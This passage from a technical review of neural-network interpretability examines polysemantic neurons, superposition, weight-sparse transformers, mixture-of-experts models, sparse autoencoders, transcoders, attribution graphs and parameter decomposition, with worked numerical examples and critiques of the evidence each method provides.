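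On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. Their models, which had 10 million to 50 billion weights, then performed about as well as ordinary ones.

They then examined 60 random neurons from each of five such models and from five ordinary counterparts, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if, after a minute or two, one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of the neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary counterparts. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in its counterpart. With 60 neurons per model, that is a difference of five neurons,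 which could easily be due to chance.

The normalisation step also seems to have restored other features that the softmax had suppressed. If the softmax shrinks a pattern that is spread over many neurons, and nothing else is strongly active, normalisation enlarges the pattern again. Elhage and colleagues checked a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", and found that many more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after normalisation. The check was informal, but it is consistent with the changes in accuracy, which fell when the network could not easily spread features over neurons and recovered when it could.

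Someone who looked only at this neuron's strong activations would see one clear task and miss the others. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying this had made them more pessimistic about their measure. The increase from 35% to 60% therefore shows only that more neurons have a clear main task, which is less than the response claim requires.

### Why sparse activations are not enough

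A stricter approach allows only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained such models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and found that neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

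| The neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. The advantage remains with more features. With 100 equally common features, the loss is 4.55 if the neuron is on for one of them and 3.91 if it is on for fifty.

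Squared error would not create this preference, because both neurons in the four-feature example give an average squared error of exactly 0.5. But language models train on the logarithmic loss, which does create it, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. They turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

Their conclusion goes further than the example supports. With three neurons, the network could assign one each to A, B and C, leave all three off for D, and have zero loss. The argument therefore still depends on a shortage of neurons, but it does show that when there is a shortage, forcing activations to be sparse won't stop neurons from having several tasks.

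### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

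Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in a token's vector. This limit discourages spreading a concept over many neurons, because doing so uses up scarce connections.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For example, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one. To find the circuit for each task, they did the following:

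1. Divide the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention step, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of a token's vector.
2. Give each node a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays at its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at a target, usually 0.15.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

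The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another outputs a positive signal for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Ten layers later, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. We can follow every step, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

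However, the two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole range of training data, only some responded to exactly one thing. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

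Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average and make it use only one. The complete model made both mistakes. This is better evidence for the account than the circuit's small size, because a wrong account would be unlikely to predict such specific errors.

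### The price of sparse weights

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The larger model has more neurons, each with fewer connections. This supports the idea that networks use the same neuron for several tasks partly because they have too few neurons.

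Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even 40 million is only about a ten-thousandth of the number of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this computation is avoidable, since many neurons stop responding during training. But Gao and colleagues think networks with scattered zero weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not expect anyone to train leading models this way.

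They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They have also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A sparse model might therefore help explain a dense one, but the dense model's neurons would remain as mixed as before.

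### Are the pruned circuits real?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by less. Earlier work had shown that switching off parts of a vision network with random weights can make it perform well, so the researcher checked whether the circuits matched what the complete models did. There were four reasons to doubt it:

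- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. After phrases such as "when Leo ran,", the correct next word was "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- In one pronoun circuit, an attention step gave equal weight to every preceding word. In the complete model, the same step focused on the name.
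- Some nodes changed their meaning. One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the complete one. Another distinguished questions from other sentences only after pruning.
- Circuits often failed on new sentences that the complete model could handle. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. Pruning used only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those sentences.

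The model's final normalisation step can artificially improve a circuit's performance. Pruning removes many small contributions to a token's vector, and normalisation then enlarges the few that remain. Fixing the amount of rescaling at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

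These results count against the pruning method rather than against sparse training. They also apply less directly to the original circuits, because the researcher who ran the replication fixed removed nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had warned that using averages is not a perfect test. Their bracket circuit did predict how the complete model would behave on new inputs, which is the kind of test that the shortcut circuits failed.

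One reader of the replication had seen the same problem in related work. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove nodes in a combination where the effects of the removals happen to cancel out, leaving the right answer. The reader suggested removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit would have to work regardless of which ones were missing.

### One weight at a time

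Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning for a chosen task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the rule accounts for 75% of the weight's effect.

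A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
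| Sparse model of simple stories, from the replication | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes the parts of a model easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method. Still, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules mostly described a token and its immediate neighbours. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

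One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, so it seems to have a single task. Its nine nonzero input weights matter in different cases, though, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Sparse connections make these cases easier to see, but they don't settle whether the neuron has one job or several.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already use a kind of sparsity for efficiency. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more neurons without more computation per token. Elhage's group suggested in 2022 that this might reduce superposition.

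In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested the idea with small networks that compress invented features. One dense network had 20 dimensions for 100 features. Others split the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used a fifth or a quarter of the experts for each input. Each dimension represented fewer features as the number of experts grew, down to about one.

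These networks had a somewhat higher loss, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. With the same total number of dimensions, they reduced overlap partly by representing fewer features. Their compressed dimensions have no nonlinear function, and Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean only that features overlap less. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about superposition but not a claim about neurons.

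In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined neurons in 12 language models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense. They used the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues to test how well a few neurons could identify each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code. The best single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly in the mixture-of-experts models, but usually did much worse in the dense ones. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons.

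Total size does not explain the difference. OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only 1 billion per token, did better than a dense 7-billion-weight model from the same family. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also tended to have clearer neurons. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

But the test makes it easy for a neuron to look like the only one with its job. Herbst and colleagues scored each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If an expert receives a tenth of all French text, one of its neurons can identify French perfectly in that tenth and miss the rest. Other experts would need their own French neurons, so the first neuron would not be the only one with that job. They also report results for the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so we learn little about typical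 neurons.

Herbst and colleagues suggest describing whole experts rather than individual neurons. One expert in OLMoE promotes the closing brackets of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another promotes words typical of patents and legal documents. For most experts, a language model could use such a description to pick out the texts on which the expert was highly active. A list of experts is much shorter than a list of neurons. However, each expert contains many neurons, and its description does not cover what each one contributes.

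### Splitting neurons

Adding neurons normally adds weights, so it is hard to tell which of the two improves a network. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons without increasing the number of weights. They replaced each neuron in a partly trained network with two or four new ones, divided its inputs among them without overlap, and gave each a copy of its output weights. They then removed the smallest weights to return to the original number of weights and continued training.

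In one test, the input was 32 on-off values in eight groups of four, and the network had to detect whether all four values in any group were on. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. After Kong and colleagues split each neuron in two, accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

A random split helps because two groups can interfere fully in a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. Giving each neuron a random half of the inputs makes this about 256 times less likely. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of such overlaps falls by a factor of about 128. But a random split can also separate the four inputs of one group, which makes that group harder to detect.

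Splitting also improved several image classifiers, especially narrow ones. Jermyn and colleagues had removed connections at random, with poor results. Kong and colleagues instead kept the inputs of the split neurons separate. When they let those inputs overlap, with the same number of neurons and weights, the results were generally worse.

On real images, however, splits meant to keep related features together did no better than random ones, probably because the procedure had not found the right features. The new neurons had less overlap but did not each have one task. The method keeps the number of nonzero weights the same, but it still adds overhead because more neurons produce more activations and not all hardware handles scattered zeros well. Kong and colleagues did not test it on transformers.

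Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split neurons after training without changing what the network computes. For each neuron, their method works as follows:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most.
2. For each input, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it receives, to find what drove the neuron.
3. Group the inputs that activated the neuron for similar reasons, and create a subunit for each group.
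4. Give each incoming weight to the subunit or subunits for which it matters most, or divide it equally if there is no clear winner. Divide the bias among them too.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 for a snout, whiskers, a wheel and a windscreen, and a bias of −1. The method could divide it into a cat subunit with the snout and whiskers weights and a car subunit with the other two, each with a bias of −0.5. For a picture with a snout and whiskers, the cat subunit gives 1.5 and the car subunit gives −0.5. They add up to 1, the same value the original neuron had before its nonlinear function.

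Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They scored how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation. The original neurons scored 10.5, the subunits scored 34.1, and the best other method they tested, a type of sparse autoencoder, scored 33.0. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered image classification accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%, while the subunits left it unchanged.

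The subunits preserve the model's behaviour because the network adds them together before applying the nonlinear function. Later layers therefore still receive one activation from the mixed neuron, which does not show whether a cat or a car produced it. Bağcı and colleagues' method also treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. Removing these duplicates would shorten the list, but the subunits would then no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

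## What can be recovered in place of single neurons?

The subunits that Bağcı and colleagues split off from neurons still belong to particular neurons. Researchers can also leave the trained network as it is and describe it in units other than its neurons. They use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in a layer's activations, a transcoder to replace the layer with a wider one that is easier to analyse, and parameter decomposition to split the weights into pieces. All three methods produce lists of parts, often with convincing labels, and readers can easily believe more about such a list than the evidence supports.

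### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues grade the evidence for a recovered feature by the claim it supports. The table illustrates their six levels with the feature "the text is in French".

| Level | Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the feature. | The activations help to guess the language. |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers the feature to a stated accuracy. | One weighted sum identifies French 99% of the time. |
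| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction. | A direction learned from unlabelled activations matches the network's direction for French. |
| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. | It predicts French text equally well. |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. | Suppressing it makes the model continue in English. |
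| 6. Faithful explanation | The account predicts the results of tests it was not fitted to. | It predicts which odd sentences the model will mistake for French. |

Evidence for one level is not necessarily evidence for another. In the random layer of Hänni and colleagues, for example, every AND is accessible, even if no later computation uses it. An exact copy of a layer would pass the substitution test without explaining anything about the layer. Evidence for level 6 is rare, but the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues provided some when it correctly predicted two mistakes.

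### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a latent, with input weights *e*ᵢ, a bias *b*ᵢ and a direction *d*ᵢ. Given an activation vector *x*, the SAE computes the latents' activations and then the reconstruction:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *c* is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

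‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. It includes the length of *d*ᵢ because otherwise halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

In a small example, the vectors have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). Each latent's input weights equal its direction, and the biases and *c* are zero.

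| Features present | Vector | Activations of A, B and C | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at strength 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| A at 3 and B at 2 | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 0 | (3, 2) |
| A and C, each at 1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | (0.16, −0.32) |

In the first row, both numbers in the vector are nonzero, but a single latent accounts for both, with a penalty of 2*λ*. With directions only along the axes, a dictionary would need two latents, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6 and a penalty of 2.8*λ*. If such vectors are common, training favours a dictionary that includes C. The last row shows the interference that overlapping directions cause when their features occur together.

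The penalty also makes latent activations smaller than the true strengths of their features. If C has a true strength of 2, the loss is (2 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 2 − *λ*/2, or 1.9 when *λ* is 0.2. Some newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Training rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations, but neither term in the loss measures what a latent means or how the network uses *x*. Researchers hope that the shortest description consists of the network's features.

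### Why 34 million latents are not 34 million features

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained on the vector passed between blocks for each token rather than on the activations of MLP neurons. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
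|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to neuroscience or transport infrastructure. When Templeton and colleagues changed the activations of selected latents, the model's output changed in ways that fitted the latents' labels. This is evidence of causal use (level 5), but only for the latents they tested, which they chose as clear examples. They also tuned the size of the changes by hand.

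Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, so it is not a count of the model's features. Even the number of live latents depends on the sample, because some "dead" latents, like some of the inactive neurons in OPT, may respond only to very rare inputs. Templeton and colleagues also describe their set of features as incomplete.

A dictionary can have too many latents or too few. In a wide dictionary, several narrow latents may replace one for a broader feature, which researchers call splitting. Some splits may reflect distinctions that the network makes. Others come from the training objective, as Makelov and colleagues showed with artificial data that had only two true features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. In the results that Shi and colleagues review, a dictionary with 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide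 range of penalties. If a dictionary is too narrow, training can instead merge features that often occur together into one latent.

Splitting weakens the claim to identification (level 3) and any attempt to count features by counting latents. It doesn't necessarily weaken substitution, because a split dictionary can still reconstruct the activations very well.

### Inactive latents and missing features

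A latent can also have a good label and still be inactive on some inputs that fit it. Suppose one feature is "the word begins with S" and another is "the word is *short*", with perpendicular directions *w*₁ and *w*₂ of length 1. The word "short" has both features, so its vector is *w*₁ + *w*₂. Two dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
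| One latent for each feature | "begins with S" and "short" | 2*λ* |
| The "short" latent has direction *w*₁ + *w*₂ | "short" only | 1.41*λ* |

Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "short" latent has absorbed the information about the first letter. The "begins with S" latent can still be active on all other words that begin with S.

Chanin and colleagues found this absorption in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. According to Shi and colleagues, a latent that generally detected words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a latent for the word itself took its place. Ablating the word's latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while ablating any other latent had little effect. Ablating the word's latent no longer had this effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that represented the letter.

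Absorption means that an inactive latent is weak evidence that its feature is absent. This reduces accessibility (level 2) when the feature is read from that latent alone, even if a weighted sum of the original activations would identify the letter reliably. An alarm based on a deception latent, for instance, could miss some deception. A Matryoshka SAE reduces the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so that broad latents cannot rely on narrow ones. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance. However, the researchers impose this hierarchy, and the network itself may not be organized that way.

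### Two runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE identifies the network's own features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. The evidence is mixed. Leask and colleagues trained two small SAEs independently, and 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. But SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, not its activations, learned different latents in each run.

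In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues also review, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear across runs. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information useful for reconstruction and prediction. Many of the others were tied to rare surface details of the text. But they lay in a low-dimensional space that did reappear, so the runs seemed to represent the same information along different axes.

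The ambiguity is the same as in the rotated two-neuron layer. For the unstable latents, the evidence supports the claim that the information is accessible, but not that the directions have been identified.

Latents also may not be the smallest units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own directions for each latent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that latents are often combinations of simpler concepts, but they did not test whether GPT-2 uses those simpler concepts.

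### High scores from random directions

Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers usually judge an SAE by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found the right directions. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

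When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them for the most common features. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, this fourth kind recovered 99.9% of the directions, while the kind with the next best-known design recovered three out of 3,200. The directions were therefore recoverable in that setting, and the other SAEs reconstructed the activations in a different way.

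Korznikov and colleagues then used Gemma 2 2B to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. They measured how much variance the SAE explained, how well a label predicted when a latent was active, how well a single latent identified a concept, and how well changing latents altered one fact without altering others.

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline with constrained directions |
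|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Prediction from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good label is therefore poor evidence for identification. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that random directions in BERT also seemed meaningful. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

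The "close to random" condition still let the directions turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can have an overlap of about 0.6 with a new target, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.02, so the constrained SAEs could learn a good deal. With fixed directions, an SAE explained only 58% of the variance and did worse at changing facts, but it could still match a trained SAE at identifying a concept from one latent. Of the four tests, that one is the least informative about whether training found the right directions.

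Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. Other tests do distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. For example, when Makelov and colleagues tried to control a known circuit in GPT-2 by editing a few latents, an SAE with fixed random directions did much worse than trained SAEs.

Chess is another useful test because the position of every piece is known. Shi and colleagues report that single latents from the best SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board. The score was 0.11 for SAEs trained on a transformer that had not itself been trained, so the first SAEs had captured something the model learned. But simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs had missed or scattered much of the information.

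### Days of the week

Some features may not have a single direction to find. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, and the months as points around another. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. A weighted sum along Monday's direction then has these values:

| Day | Value along Monday's direction |
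|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

One number cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so reading the day completely requires at least two directions. An SAE can instead give each day its own latent. With a bias of −0.7, for example, the latent for Monday is active only on Monday. Seven such latents identify every day correctly, but treating them as separate detectors leaves out the order of the days. A network could work out "two days after Monday" by rotating a point around the circle, and a reader could not tell this from the seven labels.

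There is some evidence that models use these circles. Engels and colleagues replaced only the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with the same part from another prompt. This reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activations. But GPT-2 small also has clear circles and answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clear circle does not establish that a model computes with it. Prieto and colleagues also showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle. The circle may therefore be one two-dimensional feature or a by-product of several one-dimensional ones.

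Bhalla and colleagues used five kinds of SAE to look for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs usually covered a curve with many overlapping local latents instead of a small group that spanned it. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. A researcher might describe each latent correctly and still not notice that they belong to one structure. Curved features are therefore harder to identify even when reconstruction is good. They also make it unclear whether the week should count as one feature, two or seven.

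### Replacing a layer's computation

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computes them. A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. Its latents read the input of an MLP layer, and training makes their combined output match the layer's output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda minimised the average of

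‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ,

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and *z*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i*. The result is a wider layer in which few units are active at a time.

The main advantage is that connections between layers become easy to calculate. The direct contribution of a latent *i* to the input of a later latent *j* is

*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ),

where *d*ᵢ is the earlier latent's output direction and *e*ⱼ is the later one's input weights. Suppose a "Texas" latent has an activation of 3, and its output direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the input weights of a "say a capital" latent. It then contributes 1.5. Only the 3 depends on the prompt. With SAEs, the same path would pass through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection itself would change from prompt to prompt.

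The fixed part lets researchers learn about a latent without looking at any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would contribute most to one latent in GPT-2 small and found surname endings, mostly Polish, such as "owsky" and "kowski". In a blind comparison of 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from Pythia 410M, they judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents to be interpretable. That difference is too small to matter, which suggests that transcoders make the calculation easier without making latents much harder to interpret.

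The fixed connections belong to the transcoder, so they describe the model only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Olah and colleagues raise another concern in a report they label low-confidence. If the directions of many features overlap, part of the 0.5 between "Texas" and "say a capital" could be accidental interference rather than a connection the network uses.

### Attribution graphs and what they leave unexplained

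Researchers at Anthropic extended the method with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. From these they build attribution graphs, which trace how the model reaches an answer to one prompt:

1. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's latents.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values for the prompt.
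3. Add an error node at every layer and token position, containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes to later nodes and to the answer, and remove the nodes that contribute little.

With the error nodes included, the replacement gives exactly the model's original output on that prompt. This only weakly supports the substitution, because the error nodes guarantee a match however poor the transcoder is.

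The size of the unexplained part is therefore more informative than the match. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, followed paths that avoided error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer reached 37%. Part of the improvement probably comes from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through an error node. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

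SAEs also leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and widening the dictionary may not fix this. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of unexplained variance with the formula 0.186 + 2.708 × *w*^(−0.317), where *w* is the number of latents in the dictionary. The formula gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and approaches 18.6% as *w* grows. That limit is an extrapolation, and a different method might get below it. But larger dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are not just random noise.

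Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much behaviour an SAE captures. In one model, an SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An experiment on a different decomposition found a large effect from a component with only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. When researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining 93–94%. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance could therefore miss much more or much less than 35% of the model's behaviour.

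For faithful explanation (level 6), the graphs would have to predict the effects of new interventions. An Anthropic update from May 2026 tested this with groups of latents that looked alike but had different effects. A language model ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to produce a given change. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated the latents most. Also showing it which later latents they influenced improved the score only to 0.381.

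The circuits of ordinary neurons that Arora and colleagues built are an alternative to such graphs for explaining a single answer. They don't use a replacement layer, so they don't need error nodes to account for that layer's errors.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids replacing the layer by dividing its actual weights. It writes a weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

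*W* = Σ𝑐 *u*𝑐*v*𝑐ᵀ + Δ.

Each piece measures how strongly the input points along *v*𝑐 and adds that multiple of *u*𝑐 to the output. The matrix Δ contains whatever the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for features in superposition.

Infinitely many sums of pieces give the same matrix, so choosing one takes further requirements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) requires that only a few pieces matter for any one input, that each piece is as simple as possible, and that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces doesn't change the output.

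The last requirement keeps pieces from looking unimportant only because their effects cancel. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would miss that removing either one alone changes it by 3. The same kind of cancellation can make a pruned circuit look better than it is. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so training includes a search for the removals that do the most damage.

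Shi and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, dividing the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers into 38,912 pieces. They report that roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of these were live, meaning that they were at least sometimes important, and that this number barely changed when they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original. In contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew with dictionary size. This is some of the best evidence so far that a method can find a number of units that the researchers did not choose.

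That number is also some evidence against the capacity argument. The decomposition found fewer live pieces than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though the pieces cover the attention layers too. If each piece did exactly one job, this network would not do more jobs than it has neurons. But a later version, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), mentions pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along *v*𝑐 or against it. Training also penalises each additional important piece, so the method may leave out rare jobs that hardly affect the average output. The result is too weak to refute premise 3, but a similar count in a much larger model would be a serious problem for it.

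The pieces also do not fully meet the standard set for them. A 320-step search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. This weakens the claim that the pieces explain the model faithfully, because treating them as irrelevant leads to wrong predictions about what happens when they are removed. The evidence for causal use is better, because Braun and colleagues changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a few weights by hand.

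### How large a model?

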